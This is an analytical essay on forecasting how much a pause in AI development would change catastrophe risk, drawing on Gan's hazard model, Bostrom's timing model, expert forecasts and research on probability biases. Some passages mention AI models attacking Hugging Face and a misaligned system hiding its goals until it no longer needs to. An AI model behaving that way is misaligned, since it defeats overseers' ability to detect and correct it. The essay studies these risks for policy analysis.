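*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to the paper on secret cheating, gives the most explicit account of how the two combine. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and models its risk as a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened yet.

Hazards add up over time and across companies. A hazard of 1% a month comes to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. If three companies each posed a 1% monthly hazard for 18 months, the total would be 0.54 and the probability about 42%.

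In Gan's equation, the hazard in any month has two sources, and safety knowledge reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State hazard is the danger of keeping a system of a given ability in use. It builds up over time because each month brings new chances for something to go wrong. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far AI advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge means methods for aligning, inspecting and testing AI. What researchers learn now still helps with later, stronger systems.

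A complete pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Safety research also continues. In Gan's baseline, a month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by 8.3%, which compounds to a 64% reduction over a year.

Gan applies the equation to the 18 months between automated software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe in this period is 75%, or a total hazard of 1.386. Pausing for a year at the start cuts the hazard to 0.493, and the year of waiting adds only 0.018 because AI in the model is not yet very dangerous at that stage. The resulting chance of catastrophe is 40%.

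### Where the numbers come from

The 40% is an input to Gan's model, not a finding. Gan took both 75% and 40% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, treated the second as the risk after a year's pause, and calculated how productive safety research must be to lower the risk from one to the other. Citing the 0.36 as evidence that a year's delay would nearly halve the risk is therefore circular. Gan acknowledges this and says nobody knows how productive safety research is.

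Gan also assumes that state and step hazard contribute equally at full speed, and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* use the same model, so the three papers' agreement isn't independent support for it.

The table holds the 75% fixed and varies only how much safety research achieves. It applies Gan's pause formula to a two-year pause at the start of the 18 months.

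| Productivity of safety research | Later hazard removed per month | Chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 8.3% | 18% |
| Half the baseline | 4.2% | 41% |
| A quarter | 2.1% | 58% |
| A tenth | 0.9% | 69% |
| A fiftieth | 0.2% | 75% |
| None | 0% | 76% |

Delay stops helping at about a fiftieth of the baseline, because below that, two more years of using existing AI add more risk than researchers remove. The threshold is this low only because Gan assumes that AI at the start of the period is nearly harmless, with a hazard of about 0.24% a month.

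Waiting becomes more dangerous as AI improves. On Gan's figures, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would stop helping about two months before the end of the 18 months. The AI Futures Project still wants most of the extra time to come late, because smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of research achieves the same amount at every stage, so it leaves out this benefit. For a month's pause to reduce the risk as much 15 months in as at the start, safety research would have to be nearly twice as productive by then.

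The risk also depends on how companies use their spare chips. In the model, researchers learn half as fast if companies use all their compute to serve customers, and about 2.2 times as fast if the compute from capability research goes to safety instead. A two-year pause leaves a 41% chance of catastrophe in the first case and about 3% in the second. The example pause lets companies choose, and many would presumably use the chips to serve paying customers.

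*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a second country. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, and a two-year mutual pause with extra safety research cuts it to 7%. But this assumes the danger ends everywhere once the first country reaches the most advanced AI, for example because it can then protect the world from the other's systems. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country reaches that level too, the pause only cuts the risk from 99% to 79%. Even under the first assumption, the 7% rises to 26% if the dangerous period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18.

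### Published estimates and their conditions

The AI Futures Project gave its 75% and 40% figures "for the sake of example". It imagined that independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the US government caps that risk, while the United States stays ahead of China. The 40% figure is therefore for regulation in one country, not a multi-country pause.

In the interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

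A much larger group, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a different question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the forecasts the panel made between 19 May and 10 June. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). An event counted as a catastrophe only if AI directly caused it and more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) died within five years.

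| Forecaster | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (example) | Irreversible AI takeover | Full speed, with 18 months from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts | 75% |
| AI Futures Project (example) | Irreversible AI takeover | The US government caps each company's risk | About 40% |
| Kokotajlo | Total catastrophe | Plan A happens | About 15% |
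| Median expert on the panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 10% |
| Median expert on the panel | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Slow AI progress by 2030 | 2% |

Subtracting one row from another makes sense only if both come from the same forecaster and concern the same outcome. A takeover might not kill anyone at first. The AI Futures Project admits that it is hard to say when a takeover becomes irreversible, which could be as early as the day a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centre.

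Kokotajlo's 15% is also a poor guide to the example pause. Plan A gives researchers about a decade and help from AIs as capable as human experts, and it lets the pause continue if alignment remains unsolved. The example pause gives them two years, with AI near its 2028 level. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone probably couldn't solve alignment even in a decade.

The panel's two figures come closest to a comparison. In its slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in its rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The 8-point gap between the figures probably overstates what the example pause would achieve. The pause might keep AI out of the rapid scenario until the end of 2029, but companies could reach it soon afterwards. The figures are also conditional forecasts, so some of the gap may reflect other differences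 between slow and fast worlds.

The risk without a pause limits how much a pause can achieve. Halving a 75% risk removes 37.5 percentage points, while halving a 10% risk removes 5. Someone who starts from the panel's 10% can't consistently expect a pause to prevent more than 10 points of risk. Gan cites other estimates, including a 25% risk of an AI takeover by 2100 from the forecasting group Samotsvety in 2022, and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

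The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median probability was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies a probability of about 15% by that year. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Companies and criminals could cause either with existing models, so a halt on training would do little to prevent them in its first years.

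### Could a pause make AI more dangerous?

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would hold back alignment research. Researchers align an AI system by watching how it behaves, correcting what goes wrong and trying again. A pause would have forced them to test every idea on GPT-4, then the leading model, or on something weaker. Belrose thought companies could already align GPT-4 quite well, so there was little left to learn from it. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020, when alignment researchers had no capable general model to study. They mostly worked on theory, which in her view did little good and sometimes misled people.

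Belrose was optimistic about gradual progress because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Her main fear was that compute overhang would cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ended, leaving researchers to face AI far stronger than anything they had practised on. She also expected research to move to less careful companies and countries, but she assumed a pause that left out major countries, so this objection applies less to the example pause.

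Governments didn't pause AI development, and later events support part of her argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which gave researchers a failure to study that they would probably never have seen if development had stopped permanently at GPT-4. But the attack also counts against her optimism, because GPT-4's good behaviour turned out to be a weak guide to how later models would behave.

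Her comparison with the years before 2020 is also dated, because a pause that began in 2028 would leave researchers with models that can do much of the research themselves. Gan notes that Dario Amodei considers safety research far more productive with today's models than it was a few years ago.

Kokotajlo makes a deeper objection to learning by trial and error. A capable system that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer needs to, so researchers would see nothing to correct. Belrose had already responded to this kind of worry, arguing that training adjusts the whole network, including whatever produces a secret plan, and should tend to remove a plan that doesn't help the system score well. Neither argument settles how training would affect systems much more capable than today's.

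Gan's equation can represent the first half of Belrose's case. Suppose researchers learn at the baseline rate for a year and then have nothing left to learn from the 2028 models. The second year of a two-year pause would then not reduce the risk, and the chance of catastrophe after the pause would be 41% instead of 18%.

The equation can't represent Belrose's fear of a sudden jump, because it makes each step equally dangerous at any speed. A forecaster can include the jump by multiplying all the hazard after the pause by some factor. With safety research at its baseline productivity, that factor would have to be nearly eight to cancel the benefit of a two-year pause. If safety research were only a quarter as productive, which is Belrose's other worry, a factor of 1.6 would be enough, so the two worries together are a much stronger objection than either alone.

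### The cost of waiting

A pause could also do harm by delaying the benefits of superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die immediately from surgery but will eventually die without it. Superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 124 million over two years.

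Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, counts only the interests of people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately rather than never would then raise their life expectancy as long as

(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. This is a claim about average lifespan. It doesn't establish that anyone should accept a 97% risk.

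The choice between developing superintelligence now and never developing it is also the least relevant one for a two-year pause. When Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time, waiting is often the best choice in his model. The table shows selected results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly cut in risk from safety work | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
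|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when safety work reduces the risk slowly. If the work is very fast, the risk soon becomes small, and if it achieves almost nothing, waiting has little point unless the starting risk is very high.

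The AI Futures Project's example would favor a pause in Bostrom's model, although people often cite his paper against one. Gan's baseline implies that safety research cuts later hazard by 64% a year. If the risk of a launch started at 75% and fell at that rate, the best delay under Bostrom's method would be about 3.4 years. If the risk started at 10%, the best delay would be about 1.4 years, so a two-year delay would be somewhat too long.

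Bostrom would usually favor moving quickly to AI of roughly human ability, then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the actual system to study. The example pause instead starts on a fixed date, whatever AI can do by then. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. For instance, a pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.

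One reply is that people could still use existing models for medical research during the pause, and ordinary medicine would keep improving. The pause would also delay superintelligence by less than two years if companies made up some of the lost time afterwards. Both effects would reduce the harm from waiting but not remove it. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom rejects Bostrom's conclusion more fundamentally in *full speed ahead*. He is 58, considers it abhorrent to speed up AI in present circumstances, and fears that the race could kill him before he is 65. He is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom counts, so his objection doesn't depend on putting future generations first.

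### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes would end if people knew more. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects responses to the plan, including two opposite factual objections. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. If he is right, the starting risk is low and a pause would prevent little. Nate Soares of MIRI considers the danger very high but expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. If so, extra time would help little unless the work produced warnings clear enough to persuade governments to shut down development completely. Lee and Soares could both estimate that Plan A would remove little risk, for almost entirely different reasons.

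Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% also depends on a factual claim about medicine, that superintelligence would extend average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If it extended average remaining life only to 60 years, the break-even risk would fall to 33%.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. Suppose the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 1% a year. In Bostrom's model, launching superintelligence at once is best if every future year of life counts equally. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, it is best to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

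The largest difference in values concerns people who don't exist yet. Someone who wants humanity to have a long future may accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction, as Bostrom showed in 2003. His new paper leaves that perspective for later work. Even if only people alive now count, parents who care more about their children's survival than their own may prefer to wait longer than the model recommends.

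A forecaster should report the change in risk separately from any judgement about whether the delay is worth it, because two governments could agree that a pause would cut the risk from 10% to 6% and still make different decisions about whether to pause.

### A range for the example pause

The earlier question on catastrophe covered the probability of an incident that kills at least 1 million people before 2036. A pause could lower that probability just by moving the danger past the deadline. Suppose dangerous AI would arrive at the start of 2034 and create a constant 1% chance of such an incident each month. The risk by 2036 would be 21%. If a pause delayed its arrival by a year, the risk would fall to 11%, even if researchers learned nothing in that time and the same danger continued for decades. The range below therefore covers the whole transition to very advanced AI, with no fixed deadline.

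It uses a shortcut based on Gan's equation. If a pause multiplies later hazard by M, then

risk with the pause = 1 − (1 − risk without it)^M

This leaves out the risk of continuing to use existing AI during the pause, which by Gan's figures would add at most about two percentage points.

A two-year pause might delay later milestones by roughly 10 to 18 months, based on the earlier estimates of catch-up after the limit lifts. In the favourable case, researchers gain 18 months and use them as productively as in Gan's baseline, so M is 0.21. In the middle case, they gain 12 months but use them half as productively, so M is 0.6. In the unfavourable case, they learn nothing useful and a surge after the pause makes development 20% more dangerous, so M is 1.2.

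| Risk without a pause | Favourable case | Middle case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 56% | 81% |
| 25% | 6% | 16% | 29% |
| 10% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The effect of the example pause ranges from a cut of 50 percentage points to an increase of six. A forecaster could give the middle case a weight of one half and the others a quarter each, though these weights are also a judgement. The pause would then cut the risk by about 20 points if it started at 75%, 8 points at 25%, 3 points at 10% and 0.7 points at 2%. Two forecasters who agree about the value of the extra time can therefore differ by a factor of nearly 30 on how much risk the pause removes.

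## Handling frightening scenarios whose probability is uncertain

The most feared outcomes of pausing AI, or of not pausing, are also the ones with the least data. Opponents of a pause fear a ban that never ends, a worldwide surveillance regime, a secret breakthrough by the least careful country, and a war over enforcement. Supporters fear that without a pause people will lose control of AI. Forecasters have no base rate for any of these outcomes, but they can ask the same questions about all of them.

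### What each side fears

Most of these fears came up in a 2023 debate that Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises. Nora Belrose argued that illegal laboratories would care less about safety than legal ones, that countries in a pause would be tempted to go to war with those outside it, and that a treaty could succeed only with some degree of global tyranny. The worry about tyranny comes from the falling cost of training. If somebody could eventually train a dangerous model on a laptop, governments would have to monitor or restrict laptops to enforce a pause.

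A permanent ban on AI frightens people because AI might prevent other disasters. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI, humanity had a more than 50% chance of being dead or close to social collapse within 100 years.

Supporters share some of these fears. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that development might go underground, that AI might become taboo for good, and that enforcement might require military force in extreme cases. The group considers pausing too late the most likely failure.

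| Scenario | What would have to happen | How it could happen under the opposite policy | Could people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Governments keep renewing the limit | A disaster in an unrestricted world leads to a harsher ban | Yes, though perhaps only after decades |
| Worldwide surveillance | Training gets cheap enough to hide, so governments watch ordinary computers | Governments use unrestricted AI to watch their citizens | Perhaps not, if the regime can crush opposition |
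| Secret breakthrough | A careless country hides enough chips and builds dangerous AI before anyone stops it | The same country wins an open race | Not if it loses control of the AI |
| War over enforcement | A government attacks a suspected secret site and its rival retaliates | A government that is losing the race attacks its rival's data centres | No |
| Loss of control | Companies build AI they can't control, and nobody stops it in time | It happens after the pause ends, or in a secret project | No |

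People most often leave out the third column. These outcomes could all happen with or without a pause, so the forecaster needs two probabilities for each.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, because the detail is one more thing that has to be true. People often judge the more detailed story more probable, an error called the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

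Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely both are to happen, and that the first probability, which is higher, raises their estimate of the second. People could overestimate the probability of a war between the United States and China in 2029 in the same way if the question also mentioned a hidden data centre and an American air strike.

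Counting cases helps people avoid judging a narrow group to be larger than the broad group that contains it. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. When the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. This is a good reason to imagine 1,000 futures instead of one, as in the earlier example of the alarming and calm worlds.

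A longer description can also raise the probability people assign to an event, even if it adds no conditions. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, proposes that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Breaking a possibility into its parts, or "unpacking" it, makes it seem more likely.

*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports that doctors judged possibilities more likely when they were named. In one study, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. Others were given three more named diagnoses, and assigned those three and the remainder 69% in total, although together they covered the same illnesses as the first group's "none of the above".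 In Tel Aviv, four groups of experienced doctors each judged the probability of a different outcome for a patient after a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four averages added up to 164% rather than 100%.

The effect has limits. Half of a group of students judged the same patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay, the other half judged his chance of dying, and the answers added up to 99%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, cites experiments in which such pairs added up to less than 100%.

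Belrose's case against a pause listed ten bad effects. People who have just read all ten will probably think failure more likely than people told only that a pause might fail. That doesn't make the longer list misleading, since it may remind readers of dangers they had overlooked. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail, which here means describing the dangers of continuing AI development just as fully.

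Even a balanced list of scenarios can make forecasts less accurate. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes an exercise in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, but to 158% on average once Tetlock had divided it into detailed scenarios. The experts who were normally the most accurate, because they drew on many different ideas, reached 209%. Even after they were made to adjust their numbers to add up to 100%, their forecasts were less accurate than before the exercise. A forecaster should therefore write down a probability for the plain outcome before reading or writing any scenarios, and keep it for comparison.

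Merely imagining an event may make it seem more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments on this. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking students to explain the victory as well made no difference. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record, so the effect isn't entirely reliable.

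Hopeful stories benefit from this too. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, invites readers to imagine a "Pause World" with democratic oversight, independent science and relief from the stream of AI news. Each of these is a separate condition. For example, the United States and China could sign a pause and run it in secret, with no democratic oversight.

### When fear replaces the probability

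Strong emotion can make people ignore probability, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. His paper *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid a risk. The median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10.

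Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment rose by 173% when he described the cancer plainly and by 81% when he described it gruesomely. The difference was in the direction he expected but wasn't statistically significant.

These choices were hypothetical, many of them were made by students, and nobody has measured how large such effects are in forecasts about AI. These effects are a reason to check a frightening forecast, but not to lower its probability automatically, because an accurate forecast of a disaster would also be frightening.

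### Dismissing what has never happened

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. Sunstein mentions a study in which people learned that their chance of dying on a car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% of them said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. He thinks one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a government can't, because if 200 million people each face that risk, about 400 of them will die.

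The fact that a catastrophe has never happened is often weak evidence that the risk is low. If advanced AI carried a 26% risk of catastrophe each year, companies would still have about a 5% chance of running it for ten years without one (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). Ten safe years therefore rule out only very high annual risks, and they are even weaker evidence about later, stronger systems.

The same caution applies to fears about a pause. Astral Codex Ten calls it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. This is a reasonable argument from history, though few past treaties had to control something that might one day run on a laptop. The article also observes that people a century ago would have thought only a police state could nearly stop housebuilding in California.

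### Working through one scenario

Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that most large economies will monitor private computers and use the results against political opponents for at least 20 years. In one scenario, the example pause grows into such a system in four steps. All the figures are invented.

| Step | First estimate | Estimate if the earlier steps have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Governments extend the pause with no end date | 0.2 | 0.2 |
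| Training gets cheaper, so inspectors start to monitor private computers | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Governments use the monitoring against opponents | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The system lasts at least 20 years | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.5% | 3% |

The right-hand column is the correct one to multiply. Governments that had extended the pause indefinitely would probably still be frightened of AI, and so more willing than today's governments to inspect private computers. A government already using the system against its opponents would find it easier to keep the system running.

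The 3% covers only one route to the outcome, so the forecaster adds the others. She also estimates each route without a pause.

| Route to lasting surveillance | With the pause | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the pause, through the four steps | 3% | 0% |
| A response to an attack that used AI | 2% | 3% |
| Governments adopt AI surveillance to keep power | 4% | 5% |
| Total | 9% | 8% |

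She can add these probabilities only if she has defined the routes so they don't overlap. The last two are slightly more likely without a pause because more capable AI arrives sooner. On these figures, surveillance is a serious danger, but the pause adds only one percentage point to it. An opponent who blamed the pause for the whole 9% would exaggerate its effect ninefold. Quoting only the 0.5%, as a supporter might, would leave out most of the ways it could happen.

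### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objects to this way of calculating. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives his example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%, and Trump won the nomination.

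The article finds several faults in forecasts like this. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume earlier ones succeeded, because it is hard to imagine how much a surprising success would change their minds. They overlook ways to skip a stage, as Trump did when he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone who wants a small answer can get one by adding stages. Ten stages at 70% each give about 3%. Yudkowsky calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises people not to use it.

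The objection goes too far. The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any errors come from the probabilities people put into it. The article accepts that a low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable. Breaking a scenario into steps is also one of the few protections against the conjunction fallacy. But the objection is a good reason to use this method as a check on a forecast rather than as its only source.

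A forecaster can test her estimates for two steps by also estimating the chance that both happen. For example, she might give a 30% chance that governments would monitor private computers if they had already extended the pause, and a 30% chance that they would then use the results against opponents. Together these imply a 9% chance of both. If she answers 25% when she considers both steps together, her first estimates were too low. She can also imagine herself in 2035, with private computers already monitored, and ask whether she would still give the next step only 30%.

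A third safeguard is to use the same method to estimate the risks each side fears. Someone could divide loss of control into five steps, give each a 50% chance, and get 3%. If each step were 70% likely once the earlier ones had happened, the answer would be 17%. Using the first method for loss of control and the second for surveillance would bias the comparison toward finding surveillance more likely.

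Adding up the probabilities of many separate routes to an outcome, by contrast, tends to overstate the risk. Few people will assign a probability as low as 0.01% to a route they can picture, so twenty far-fetched routes at 2% each make the outcome look 40% likely.

### A warning that failed and a danger that officials dismissed

In *The President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy said on 21 March that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, up from four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. There were between five and seven at the end of 1975, and there are nine today. The 1975 count depends on whether to include India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal, and Israel, which has never admitted to having weapons.

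Kennedy's numbers look more like a count of countries that could build the bomb than of countries that would. Many of them had reasons not to build it. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection, Sweden gave up its programme, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, made it easier for countries to hold back by giving them some assurance that their neighbours would do the same.

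Kennedy's warning shouldn't count as a simple miss, because he said nuclear weapons might spread "unless we are successful" in negotiating a test ban. The treaty was signed in August 1963, and Kennedy said in September that more than 90 governments had joined. His warning may have helped to prevent what he feared. But the treaty didn't stop India from testing underground in 1974, and American protection would have restrained some countries anyway. Nobody can now tell how much the warning, the treaty and American protection each contributed. A forecaster who wants to warn people can avoid part of this problem by publishing two probabilities, one if governments act and one if they don't.

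Officials made the opposite mistake about American house prices. In July 2005 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told CNBC that a nationwide fall was unlikely and that there had never been one. Prices had fallen nationwide during the Depression, but that was long enough ago for people to forget. Between 2006 and 2012 prices fell again, by more than a quarter, which helped cause the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

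People remember both predictions because the results were surprising, so neither is any guide to how often frightening forecasts come true.

### Keeping probability and stakes apart

A decision also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the harm it would do. The table below uses invented figures and a harm scale on which human extinction counts as 100.

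| Outcome | Harm | Probability with the pause | Probability without it | Expected loss with | Expected loss without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 100 | 6% | 10% | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Lasting surveillance | 40 | 9% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Permanent ban | 30 | 8% | 3% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| War over AI | 20 | 4% | 3% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | | 12.8 | 14.7 |

The table has no row for a secret breakthrough because its danger is mainly that it could lead to loss of control, and a separate row would count the same harm twice. The table also leaves out ordinary economic costs and the benefits of getting better AI sooner.

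On these figures the pause is better. If somebody thinks a permanent ban would be much worse, at 80 instead of 30, the totals become 16.8 with the pause and 16.2 without, so a disagreement about values makes the pause slightly worse. Somebody else might accept all the original harms but put the chance of losing control at only 2% without a pause and 1.2% with one. The totals are then 8.0 with the pause and 6.7 without, and the pause is worse because of a disagreement about facts.

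### Irreversible choices and the value of waiting

Some mistakes are permanent, so it can be worth giving something up to learn more before choosing. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow much stronger AI. The benefits are worth 8, and a catastrophe is worth −100 on the same scale. The risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, so the average is 11%. Going ahead now is worth 8 − 11 = −3, and never going ahead is worth 0.

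If a two-year pause would reveal which risk is the true one, the government could go ahead in the safer case, for a value of 6, and stop in the other. The average is 3, so waiting is worthwhile if the delay loses less value than that. If researchers would learn nothing during the pause, waiting has no value.

Supporters of a pause often use this argument, and it is a good one when a pause would produce the information. But a pause can also be hard to reverse. If there were a 20% chance that it became permanent whatever researchers found, its value would fall from 3 to 2.4. And if people learn about the danger mainly by building slightly stronger models, as Belrose thinks, the government might do better to let development continue for now and pause when the evidence gets worse. Waiting works only if the warning comes before the catastrophe and governments can still stop development.

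### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Multiplying probability by harm can give absurd results when the harm is large enough. For example, a stranger might ask for five dollars and promise to use magic to save a thousand trillion lives. Even if the chance of this is one in a trillion, the expected gain is a thousand lives. If someone thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can make up for it by promising to save more lives. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth betting on.

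Nearly everyone agrees that it would be foolish to pay a stranger who claims to have magic and promises an enormous reward, but they don't agree on why. One answer is to ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but then a person could ignore a large risk by dividing it into enough small ones. Another is to cap how much any outcome can matter, but then saving more lives beyond the cap counts for nothing. A third is to believe a promise less as it gets bigger. That seems right for the stranger's promise, but less clearly right for a scientific estimate of how many people might live in the future.

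The forecasts of 2% to 10% given earlier by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are too high to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging, as critics sometimes dismiss fears about AI. People insure against much smaller risks. The label fits the reasoning of someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion and still considers this decisive because 10^16 people might live in the future. By that calculation, the pause saves 10 million lives. But if it also raised the chance of permanent stagnation by two in a billion, and stagnation prevented the same number of lives, it would prevent 20 million. Nobody can tell one in a billion from two in a billion in forecasts like these, so nobody can use the calculation to determine whether a pause would help or harm.

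### Why uncertainty doesn't settle the question

Supporters and opponents of a pause both argue from uncertainty. Supporters say companies should stop because nobody knows whether AI is safe, while opponents say governments shouldn't interfere because nobody knows whether it is dangerous.

In the earlier example, the risk was either 2% or 20%. If it were either 10% or 12%, the government would be much less uncertain, but the average risk would still be 11% and going ahead now would still be worth −3. If the benefits were worth 14 instead of 8, going ahead now would be worth +3 with either pair of risks. The extra uncertainty matters only if the government can learn something before it has to choose, and the chance to learn can be a reason to pause or a reason to continue carefully.

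Some people would rather not use probabilities when they are this uncertain. Sunstein allows that when nobody can assign probabilities, it may make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. This rule gives no clear answer about a pause, because the worst case is human extinction either way, through an open race if there is no pause or through a secret project if there is one.

PauseAI relies on a similar rule from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is to act as if an uncertain deadline will fall on the earliest possible date. That is sensible when acting early has few downsides. An opponent of a pause could just as easily say that since nobody knows how long it would last, governments should act as if it would last forever. Each rule treats one frightening possibility as certain, so a forecaster who follows either rule stops estimating how likely that possibility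 is.

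## Deciding how much confidence the forecast deserves

The forecasts so far mix evidence with a good deal of guesswork, so a government using them needs to know how far to trust each one. Forecasters' track records on similar questions can help, and such records exist for slow political change and for progress in AI.

### Political forecasts over five to 25 years

Philip Tetlock is best known for a long study of experts' forecasts of political events one to five years ahead. The experts did less badly than people often claim. They struggled to beat simple base rates or well-informed people from other fields, but they weren't guessing at random (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*).

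The same paper scores some much longer-range forecasts. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. His 1997 questions also covered 40 possible border changes and secessions. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
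| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
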